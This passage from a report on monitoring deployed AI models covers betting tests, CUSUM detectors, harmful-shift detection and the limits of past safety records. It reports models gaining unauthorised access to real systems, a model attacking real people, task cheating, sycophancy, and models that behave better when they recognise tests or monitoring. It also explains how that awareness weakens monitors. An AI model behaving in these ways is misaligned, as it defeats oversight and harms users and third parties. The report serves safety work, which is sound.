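- **Several measures.** A developer that reports only the largest of several stakes loses the guarantee. It can average the stakes with weights set beforehand, but a large average shows only that at least one kind of harm is below its limit. To certify all of them, every stake has to reach 20.

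Other sequential methods rely on different assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a method that stops a language-model evaluation once the score is precise enough. It assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, so a model that changes during the evaluation, or an evaluator who picks questions in response to earlier answers, can invalidate the decision to stop. Netflix's test for event counts assumes a stable pattern of time between events, which is reasonable for a test lasting seconds but doubtful for one lasting days. Lindon and Malek developed tests that compare counts from two versions running side by side and allow the rates to vary over time. An AI developer could use them by keeping an older model in service as a control, but they would show only that the new model is no worse than the old one.

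## How is a change in a live model detected?

An all-clear from the betting test covers only the average harm rate over the whole record. A model that was safe for a year and became dangerous yesterday still has a low average harm rate. A developer that keeps monitoring therefore also needs a way to detect a behavioural shift, which is any change in how a deployed model behaves, whatever its cause.

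### How a long good record hides a recent change

Suppose a developer tolerates a harm rate of 0.2% and tracks the average since release. The model has handled a million interactions at a rate of 0.1%, with 1,000 harms, when its rate jumps to 1%. After *n* more interactions, the average is

(1,000 + 0.01*n*)/(1,000,000 + *n*)

This reaches 0.2% when *n* is 125,000. By then the model has been causing harm at five times the tolerated rate for all 125,000 interactions, and has caused another 1,250 harms, more than in the first million interactions.

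The delay grows with the record of good interactions. In this example it is always one-eighth the length of that record, so after ten million good interactions the developer would wait for 1.25 million more.

A betting test with a fixed bet can be even slower. Suppose the gambler bets from the first interaction that the rate is 1%, against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.2%. If the true rate stays at 0.1% for a million interactions, the gambler's original dollar shrinks to a number with almost 2,800 zeros after the decimal point. Winning the dollar back at the new rate then takes about 790,000 interactions.

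The developer could instead look only at the latest 1,000 interactions, which contain about one harm at the old rate and ten at the new one. But a short window causes many false alarms, and a long one delays detection. The best length depends on the size of the jump, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

### The cumulative sum method

The statistician E. S. Page published a better solution in 1954, the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM. It works like a gambler betting that the harm rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%. Each harmful interaction multiplies the stake by 10 (0.01/0.001), and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.991 (0.99/0.999), so it takes about 254 harmless interactions to cancel one harm. Whenever the stake falls below $1, the gambler starts again with $1, so a long good record leaves no losses to win back. Page's version adds logarithms instead of multiplying, hence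 the name. Each harm adds 2.3 to the sum, each harmless interaction subtracts 0.009, and the sum never falls below zero.

The developer raises the alarm when the stake reaches a threshold, such as $1 million, whose natural logarithm is 13.8. After the harm rate jumps to 1%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.014 per interaction, so the alarm comes after roughly 1,000 interactions. A fuller calculation that allows for the fresh starts and for the last harm carrying the stake past the threshold gives about 970. By then the model has caused about ten harms since the jump, compared with 1,250 under the running average.

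The earlier betting test had at most a 5% chance of ever making its error, but a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, because every fresh start gives it another chance to do so by luck. Statisticians therefore describe such a detector by its average run length (the average time to a false alarm) and its detection delay (the time between a shift and the alarm).

With a threshold of $1 million, the average run length is at least a million interactions. To see why, imagine that a new gambler arrives with $1 before every interaction and never starts again. As long as the harm rate stays at 0.1%, the bets are fair, so after *n* interactions the gamblers together hold $*n* on average. If they stop when their joint wealth first reaches $1 million, they must have brought at least $1 million on average, which takes an average of at least a million interactions. The CUSUM stake always equals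 the stake of the most successful gambler, so it can't exceed their joint wealth and can't reach the threshold sooner.

This bound is cautious, because at these rates the true average is about 300 million interactions between false alarms. A developer that calculates the average exactly can lower the threshold to about $3,000, accept one false alarm per million interactions, and detect the jump after about 560 interactions.

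Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and adds little delay. Each thousandfold increase adds about 490 interactions. A service with a billion interactions a day would have about 1,000 false alarms a day if it allowed one per million interactions. With a threshold of $1 trillion, it would have at most one every 1,000 days on average and still detect the jump after about 1,950 interactions. No detector can avoid the trade-off entirely. If it reliably raises an alarm after a bad stretch of a given length, it will eventually raise a false alarm when a good model produces such a stretch by chance.

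The size of the rise matters much more. The table gives the average number of interactions between the rise and the alarm when both CUSUMs have a threshold of $1 million and the rise follows a million good interactions.

| Method | Rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | Rise from 0.1% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Running average reaches 0.2% | never | 125,000 |
| CUSUM that bets on 0.2% | 34,000 | 2,400 |
| CUSUM that bets on 1% | about 1 million | 970 |

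A CUSUM tuned to detect a large jump in the harm rate is almost useless for detecting a doubling. The developer can run one tuned to each and keep the same false-alarm guarantee by doubling both thresholds, which adds only about 50 interactions to the shortest detection delay. The developer must also know the normal harm rate. If it is 0.15% instead of the assumed 0.1%, false alarms will be more frequent than planned.

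### Harmful changes and harmless ones

A CUSUM of harms reacts only when harm becomes more common. Many other detectors raise an alarm when the data change in any way, which happens constantly in a live service. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on how much damage the change does. For example, if a classifier separates two groups well and the share of one group falls from 70% to 30%, the data have changed a great deal, but the classifier works as well as before.

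One method tests the null hypothesis that the model's running risk never exceeds its pre-release risk by more than a tolerance. Risk is the average loss, such as the error rate, and the running risk is its average since release. The method calculates an upper bound on the pre-release risk and a confidence sequence for the running risk, and raises an alarm when the lower end of the sequence exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the data keep drifting. The method needs labels, meaning the correct answers or a reviewer's verdicts, for at least some cases, but they may arrive late.

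In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones, 50 at a time, and an alarm was set to go off if its error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Digits shifted within the image look the least altered to a person, but shifting was the only distortion that consistently raised errors enough to trigger the alarm. In a second experiment, with photographs of objects, only the thickest of three levels of fog did so. Human intuition was a poor guide to which changes matter, which supports measuring the rise in errors directly.

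The running average would hide a recent change in a model with a long record. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy, published by Gary Lorden in 1971, of starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any test detects a change. The average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm, is then at least 1 divided by the error level of each test. Tests at the usual 5% level would guarantee an average of only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of a million, each test needs an error level of one in a million.

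Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss stays at or below a limit at every single step. At each step, the gambler's stake is multiplied by

1 + λ(*z* − ε)

where *z* is the observed loss, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. The bet depends on earlier losses and falls to zero while these average less than the limit, so a good record costs the gambler little. Even so, the worst-case delay in their analysis grows with the length of the good period. A sliding window, which discards older results, reduces the problem.

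The betting test was tried on an image classifier that had to flag pictures from a different collection, while the share of such pictures rose in steps. The limits were a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The experiment covered many settings of the classifier and compared the betting test with a simple alarm that goes off when the average error passes 10%.

| Results used | Simple alarm: average delay | Simple alarm: settings with too many false alarms | Betting test: average delay |
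|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps |
| Latest 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| Latest 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Latest 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these rows. A shorter window made the simple alarm much faster, but mostly because it went off too easily. The betting test had stopped getting faster by the time the window was down to 50 results, and a window of ten made it slower again. The test needs the correct label after every decision, which few developers of language models could supply for more than a small sample of their traffic.

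An alarm is more useful if it indicates what changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from a labelled set of earlier cases and ranks each new case among them by how unusual it is, for instance by the gap between the prediction and the outcome. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on unusual cases has no expected profit. If the mix of inputs changes mildly, WATCH reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix, and the null hypothesis becomes that this reweighting fully explains the new data. A second series of bets uses only the inputs.

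Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the patients became somewhat younger, the second gambler's stake rose, WATCH adapted and there was no alarm. When the patients became much older than any in the earlier data, reweighting could not help and the alarm went off. It also went off when a new microbe made children unusually ill. The patients' ages had not changed, so the cause had to be a change in the relationship between age and risk. Prinster and colleagues also report better performance than earlier methods on real data. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs. They have since added it and state that the practical and experimental claims are unaffected.

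This kind of adaptation is risky when the aim is to limit harm. If more users start asking for dangerous things, reweighting may account for the new data, so WATCH can fail to raise an alarm while the harm rate rises. A developer with a maximum tolerated harm rate should monitor that rate directly and use WATCH mainly to find the cause of any increase.

### Detection with few labels or none

Reviewers can read only a small part of a popular model's traffic. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, avoid the need for labels after release by training a second model to estimate the first one's errors. The second model only has to rank most of the bad cases above the good ones, not predict the size of each error. Using labelled data from before release, they choose a cut-off above which an estimated error counts as high, then track the share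 of live cases above it. They test the null hypothesis that the average share of truly high errors has not risen by more than a set tolerance.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that cases the second model wrongly flags make up no larger a share of live traffic than they did before release. Nobody can check this without labels. For a language model, the second model would be a safety classifier. A poisoning in the news might lead thousands of people to ask harmless questions about poisons, and the classifier could wrongly flag enough of them to set off the alarm.

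Amoukou and colleagues ran the test on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They compared the results with those of the same test run on the true errors. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They also trained models on 2014 census data from one US state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied the models to other states and later years. On these real shifts, the test detected just 48% of the harmful ones, though only about 2% of its alarms were false.

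As a compromise, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines many automated verdicts with a few human ones. Suppose an AI judge flags 0.8% of all interactions as harmful. People also review a small sample, and the rate of harm they find there is 0.3 percentage points higher than the judge's. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 1.1%. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise.

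The paper tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with the correct answer and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the labelled questions alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest judge, the alarm came at step 450 on average. In an image experiment, the risk passed the limit at step 600 and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, while a method without any labels raised none.

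Adding 15 automated verdicts per step shortened a delay of 250 steps by only 30 to 80 steps. Much of the remaining delay comes from the null hypothesis, which again concerns the average since monitoring began. Most of the experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that to 5% would lengthen the delays.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

A language model's developer often knows when a shift might have happened, because it has just updated the model. It can then give the same prompts to both versions and compare their answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a betting test. The test needs only the models' answers, so an outside regulator could also use it to check that a company still offers the version the regulator approved. This report classes the test as re-evaluation,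 not monitoring, because the tester chooses the prompts.

The test works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, gives each of the two scores a value φ. It learns to give higher values to scores that are typical of the old model.
4. The gambler's stake is multiplied by (1 + φ(old) − φ(new))/e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
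5. If the stake reaches 20, the tester concludes that the behaviour has changed by more than ε. Otherwise the next prompt follows.

The distance between the two models is the largest average gap, φ(old) − φ(new), that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The stake then can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

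Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero, so that any change counted. They took three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and removed their safety training by fine-tuning, saving ten versions of each along the way. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. The test needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, fewer than 5% of runs gave a false alarm.

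A tolerance of zero is often too strict, because an update is supposed to change something. The tolerance, ε, has no natural unit, so the toxicity study set it by comparison with changes that people already understand. The smallest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The largest was 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. The study then tested five versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different group of ordinary tasks. With the smallest tolerance, the test detected a change in all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. Detection became less frequent as the tolerance approached a model's true distance from Llama 3, as it should.

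The most toxic of these models had been fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than the model trained to refuse less. A developer that retested only after safety-related changes would have missed this toxicity.

The translation study set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompts. It then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. On a standard measure of translation quality, worked examples raised Llama's score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the difference between the two models in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya was the better model, so an alarm from this test means only that something has changed, and someone still has to check the scores to see whether quality rose or fell.

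A few hundred prompts are enough to detect large changes because the prompts are chosen to bring out the behaviour and every answer gets a graded score. The same number of prompts would reveal little about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary interactions. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a run of 4,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of including it. There is also no reliable way yet to score deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) from a prompt and an answer.

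### False alarms on real data

Guarantees against false alarms depend on assumptions about the data that can fail badly in practice. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied AI models that forecast series such as weather, electricity use and traffic. A small program corrected each forecast as new data arrived, and a betting test decided when the program should adapt faster. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. If that were true, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised any alarm, but all of them did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

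The real series may have changed, in which case some alarms were correct. Han and Qu checked this with two kinds of artificial data. When they fed the test independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the test itself worked. When they ran the whole system on data without drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The scores depended on one another, partly because the program kept adjusting itself and partly because successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. Two other detectors, one of them a CUSUM, also raised alarms in all 135 original runs.

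The alarms made the forecasts worse because the system acted on them automatically. During one unusual episode in the weather data, repeated alarms made the program overreact, and its error rose to 12 times what it would have been without the test. With two of the three forecasting models, the forecasts went out of control in every run. Han and Qu traced this to one part of the response, which reset the program's estimate of its own uncertainty.

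A language model's interactions are not independent of each other. With the CUSUM that bets on a 1% rate, six harmful interactions in a row raise the stake from $1 to $1 million. One determined user can produce them in a few minutes while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. Counting each user once would help. It would also help to run the detector on past traffic from a period with no known change and count the alarms, which is a simple version of Han and Qu's main recommendation.

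The language model that scores a product, called the judge, can also change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that many companies use a judge from another provider, which may update it without notice. The score then rises or falls even though the product is the same. A common safeguard is to compare the judge with human verdicts over a rolling window and repeat a standard 5% test after every new result. In Li's experiments, this gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

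Li's solution is to have the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. One betting test monitors these items and another monitors the product. If both raise an alarm within a set distance of each other, the method concludes that the judge changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A test related to CUSUM, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected the change of model only 8% of the time.

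### What a silent detector shows

A period without an alarm is stronger evidence against a large rise in the harm rate than against a small one. If the rate jumped to 1%, the CUSUM that bets on 1% and has a threshold of $1 million would raise no alarm in the next 2,000 interactions about 5% of the time. If the rate doubled to 0.2%, it would raise no alarm about 99.8% of the time. Two thousand interactions without an alarm are therefore good evidence against a large jump before they began, but almost no evidence against a doubling. They are also weak evidence against a jump within the last few hundred interactions.

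A change that affects few users can be hard to detect in overall figures. If the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% for a group with 1% of the traffic, the overall rate rises only to 0.109%. Li found the same problem with quality scores, where a test on all topics together never detected a mild decline in one topic but separate tests for each topic did. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) also reports much longer delays when a change is local. A separate CUSUM for the affected group would detect the rise from 0.1% to 1% after about 970 of the group's own interactions, or 97,000 overall. Splitting the traffic leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact, because each interaction still enters only one detector. However, a change that affects everyone takes longer to show up in any single group, so the developer should also keep an overall detector.

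Whether a detector raises an alarm also depends on the signal it receives. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored conversations as they unfolded and raised an alarm when a safety classifier's score crossed a threshold. With a classifier trained for the task, they caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset. With a general-purpose classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in another. Suppose such a monitor flags 80% of harms when 0.1% of interactions are harmful. If attackers then find a method that raises the harm rate to 1% and cuts recall to 8%, the share of flagged interactions stays at 0.08%, and no statistical test on the flags could detect the change. A judge that becomes more lenient has a similar effect, and the new judge in Li's first experiment was slightly more lenient than the old one.

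Even with a perfect signal, the absence of an alarm does not establish that a model is safe. That requires a certifying test. Timans and colleagues show that the result of such a test holds indefinitely if the distribution never changes, but they do not guarantee this for a distribution that can shift.

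## Why might past behaviour fail to predict behaviour after monitoring ends?

Once a developer ends monitoring, no detector can warn it of a change. It then relies on an argument with two premises:

1. The harm rate was below the tolerated rate during monitoring.
2. Future interactions will resemble the monitored ones.
3. Therefore, the harm rate will stay below the tolerated rate.

A certifying test can support the first premise as firmly as the developer likes, given enough data. More data of the same kind do nothing for the second. Suppose that a share *s* of future interactions is of a kind absent from the record, with a harm rate of *h*, while the familiar kinds keep their old rate *p*. The future rate is then

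(1 − *s*)*p* + *sh*

A million interactions without harm put an upper bound on *p* of three per million. If 0.1% of future interactions are of a new kind, and 1% of those cause harm, the new kind adds ten harms per million interactions, so the total could be as high as 13. Ten million interactions without harm would lower the bound on *p* to 0.3 per million, but the total could still be as high as 10.3.

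A record does offer some evidence for the second premise if it spans changes like those to come, but each change counts as only one observation, however many interactions take place between changes. If a model has gone through 20 updates and none has pushed it over the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such updates that would do so is 14%.

### Changes to the model and its surroundings

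The most obvious threat to the second premise is the developer itself, which can change the model's weights (its learned parameters), its standing instructions or its tools. Williams and colleagues applied the same automated graders to ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models. Some of the rates, in harmful answers per 100,000, were:

| Type of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
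|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A developer could have certified GPT-5 for hateful content at a limit of 20 per 100,000, but that limit would not have held for GPT-5's successor. The self-harm rate hardly changed over two releases, but the developer could not have predicted from GPT-5's record which categories would remain stable. An update can also introduce a fault that nobody was testing for, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

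Such changes can occur even when the same model stays in service. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was also changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and making other adjustments during these periods, so the drift may have little to do with the weights.

Developers make these changes, so they know about them in advance. When the weights change, they should treat the earlier conclusion as void until a comparison with the old version shows that harm has not increased. They should do the same wherever new instructions or a new tool apply.

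Accidental changes are harder to plan for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. A later scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no other cases as serious as the four. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first group and one per 120 million in the second. The second rate would badly underestimate the risk from a model that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake.

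### New tasks, longer conversations and better attacks

Users can change the harm rate even if the developer changes nothing. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, outside tools and seasonal habits among the reasons next month's conversations may differ from last month's. The effect was modest in their data. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period and from its predecessor's, and the difference between the two sets of conversations would have changed each category's forecast by at most a factor of about 2.5. They warn against expecting the same when a model gains a major new ability, because people then bring tasks that the old conversations do not contain.

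A developer can often anticipate a new use, or at least notice it early, because it shows up in the requests before anyone has judged the answers. The earlier conclusion still holds for the old uses but doesn't extend to the new one.

Longer conversations are easy to overlook because every user starts with a short one. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

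The overall rate of harm can rise after monitoring ends because conversations get longer, even if the model behaves the same at any given length. Suppose harm occurs once in a million messages during the first 100 messages of a conversation and once in 10,000 after that. If 0.1% of messages come after the hundredth, the overall rate is 1.1 per million. If that share later grows to 5%, the rate rises to about 6 per million. Stored memory raises the same problem, because a three-month record cannot include anyone with a year of it. The developer can measure conversation length and the age of stored memory, so it should treat its conclusion as valid only up to the values that were common in the record.

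Misusers are a harder case because they learn. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, the time its experts needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

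Developing an attack that takes several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for one attacker, but once someone shares the attack, others can use it without repeating the work. Exposure should therefore be measured by how much skilled effort has gone into attacking the model. Ordinary use, such as homework questions, doesn't add to that measure, however much of it there is. A quiet period does show that no attack was in wide use at the time, but a developer can still be fairly sure that new attacks will come, without knowing when.

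 An all-clear for deliberate misuse should therefore carry an expiry date, and should lapse at once if a new method becomes public.

### Many agents at once

Harm can also depend on how many AI agents are in contact, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Suppose each agent that misbehaves messages ten others, and each message has a 1% chance of leading its recipient to misbehave too. One initial case then causes 0.1 further cases on average, those cause 0.01, and so on, for a total of about 1.1. If each agent messages 90 others, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. At 100 or more, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of agents. The agents themselves are the same in each scenario, so a record of agents working alone would not show the difference.

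A developer can anticipate the move from isolated agents to large groups in its own products, where it decides how many agents to connect. It has less control over customers who connect agents themselves. In either case, a record of how isolated agents behaved should not count as evidence about large groups.

### When a system's advice changes the outcome

Some records mislead even about the past, because the system influenced the outcomes that people use to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and may schedule a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return. Checking the predictions only on patients who had no follow-up can also mislead, because clinicians chose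 those patients partly on the algorithm's advice.

Suppose the algorithm flags 1,000 patients as high-risk. Without follow-up, 500 of them would have a 60% chance of returning and the other 500 a 20% chance, so its warnings would be right 40% of the time. If clinicians schedule appointments for the sicker half, only the healthier half remains for the check, and the warnings seem to be right only 20% of the time. Among patients rated low-risk, the bias instead makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is, because clinicians pick out the few who look ill and the rest do well.

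Feng and colleagues warn that this bias can cause false alarms or hide a real decline. They also describe a circular version, in which a hospital is more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the algorithm predicted a high risk. A larger sample does not remove the bias. The remedies are to assign follow-ups at random, where that is ethical, or to adjust for how clinicians choose whom to follow up, which requires assumptions about those choices.

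A chatbot can produce the same effect. If it wrongly tells someone that a mole is harmless, that person may never have the biopsy that would reveal the error.

Monitoring can create a feedback bias when it leads to action that lowers the recorded harm rate. Suppose a developer's classifiers block 80% of the harmful answers that a model writes. Users receive only the remaining 20%, so a developer that counts complaints will record a low harm rate. Switching off the classifiers would immediately multiply that rate by five, even with the same model and the same users. Ceasing to ban abusive accounts would have a similar but slower effect. A developer that plans to end such interventions needs an estimate of the harm rate without them, which a record collected while they were running does not directly provide.

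### Evaluation awareness

The causes so far apply even to a model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. But a model might behave differently when it recognises that it is, or may be, under test (evaluation awareness).

Current models can easily recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. AISI also reports that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when prompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, two of those models, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that they would act differently elsewhere.

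The evidence is less settled on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if it was not.

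A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits both findings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line may have had an effect because it hints at what the test is for. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

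Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Because a model's belief that it is being tested can make test results look either better or worse than real behaviour, a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

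The companies' own reports do not establish how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

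Reading what models write may not resolve the dispute, because, as the 2026 conference paper *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out, monitoring outputs will miss awareness that a model acts on but never states. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises a further finding, that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful. For a developer with a long clean record, the practical worry is that a monitor's recall, measured on an older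 model, may overstate its recall on a newer one.

### Why a larger sample does not help, and what random checks can do

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that if a model behaves well mainly because it expects to be monitored, it will behave well only in the part of deployment where it expects this.

Suppose a model causes harm in 0.01% of interactions when it expects a check and in 1% when it does not. A developer that reviews only interactions where the model expects a check will get an estimate near 0.01%. Reviewing 100 million of these interactions instead of 10,000 makes the estimate much more precise, but it will still be about 0.99 percentage points below the rate when the model expects no check.

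Random checks avoid this if the model has no way to recognise them. The developer can let the model finish its work, then draw interactions at random from the complete log. The model acted before the draw, so it could not have singled out the chosen interactions for safer behaviour. Three hundred clean interactions drawn this way bound the harm rate at 1% for the whole log, including the interactions that the model expected no one to check.

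Artificial checks have to look like real use, and for rare harms the match has to be almost perfect. The replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues built from real traffic came close. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Even so, a model that misbehaved only on the extra 0.26% of real conversations could cause up to 2,600 harms per million conversations without the replay showing any of them. Checking conversations drawn from the real log avoids this gap.

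Random checks measure behaviour only while checks are taking place. If a model behaves well because any interaction might be checked, the results may not hold after checks stop. A model with fixed weights and no memory cannot detect by itself that checks have stopped, but a web search or a change in its instructions might reveal it. People misusing the model would notice sooner, because the developer would stop closing their accounts.

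### The case for trusting an unchanged model in a narrow use

These arguments could be used against any forecast, since every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. But some deployments give good reason to expect that it will. For example, a company might use a model with fixed weights and instructions to sort its own invoices into ten categories. The model has no memory, tools or contact with other agents, and strangers cannot write to it at length. This design excludes most of the causes of change discussed here.

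Past behaviour is often a decent guide even in much less stable conditions. Williams and colleagues compared their replay method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple guess that each category's rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The replay method was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, partly because nine of the rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5. It was closer in eight of the other 11 categories, where the changes were larger and accuracy mattered most.

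By the formula at the start of this section, the invoice sorter's future rate of harm could not exceed *p* + *s*, even if every interaction of a new kind caused harm. With 30,000 independent clean interactions, the bound on *p* is 0.01%. If the tolerated rate is 0.1%, the conclusion still holds as long as *s*, the share of new kinds of input, is below 0.09% and the familiar kinds remain as safe as before. The company can estimate *s* from the invoices alone, without judging the model's answers. It has to keep checking the invoices, because a new supplier or an invoice with hidden instructions could end the stability that the argument depends on.

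## When has later evidence overturned an early finding of safety?

AI developers and drug companies have sometimes judged a product safe, or at least good enough, and later had to change their minds. In a few cases they needed more data, but in others they had plenty and had either measured the wrong thing or not acted on a warning. Monitoring for longer before giving an all-clear would have helped only in the cases where they needed more data.

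### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evidence before the release was mostly good. The prepared tests of the model's behaviour gave no cause for alarm. In an A/B test, where a small group of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease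 and released the model.

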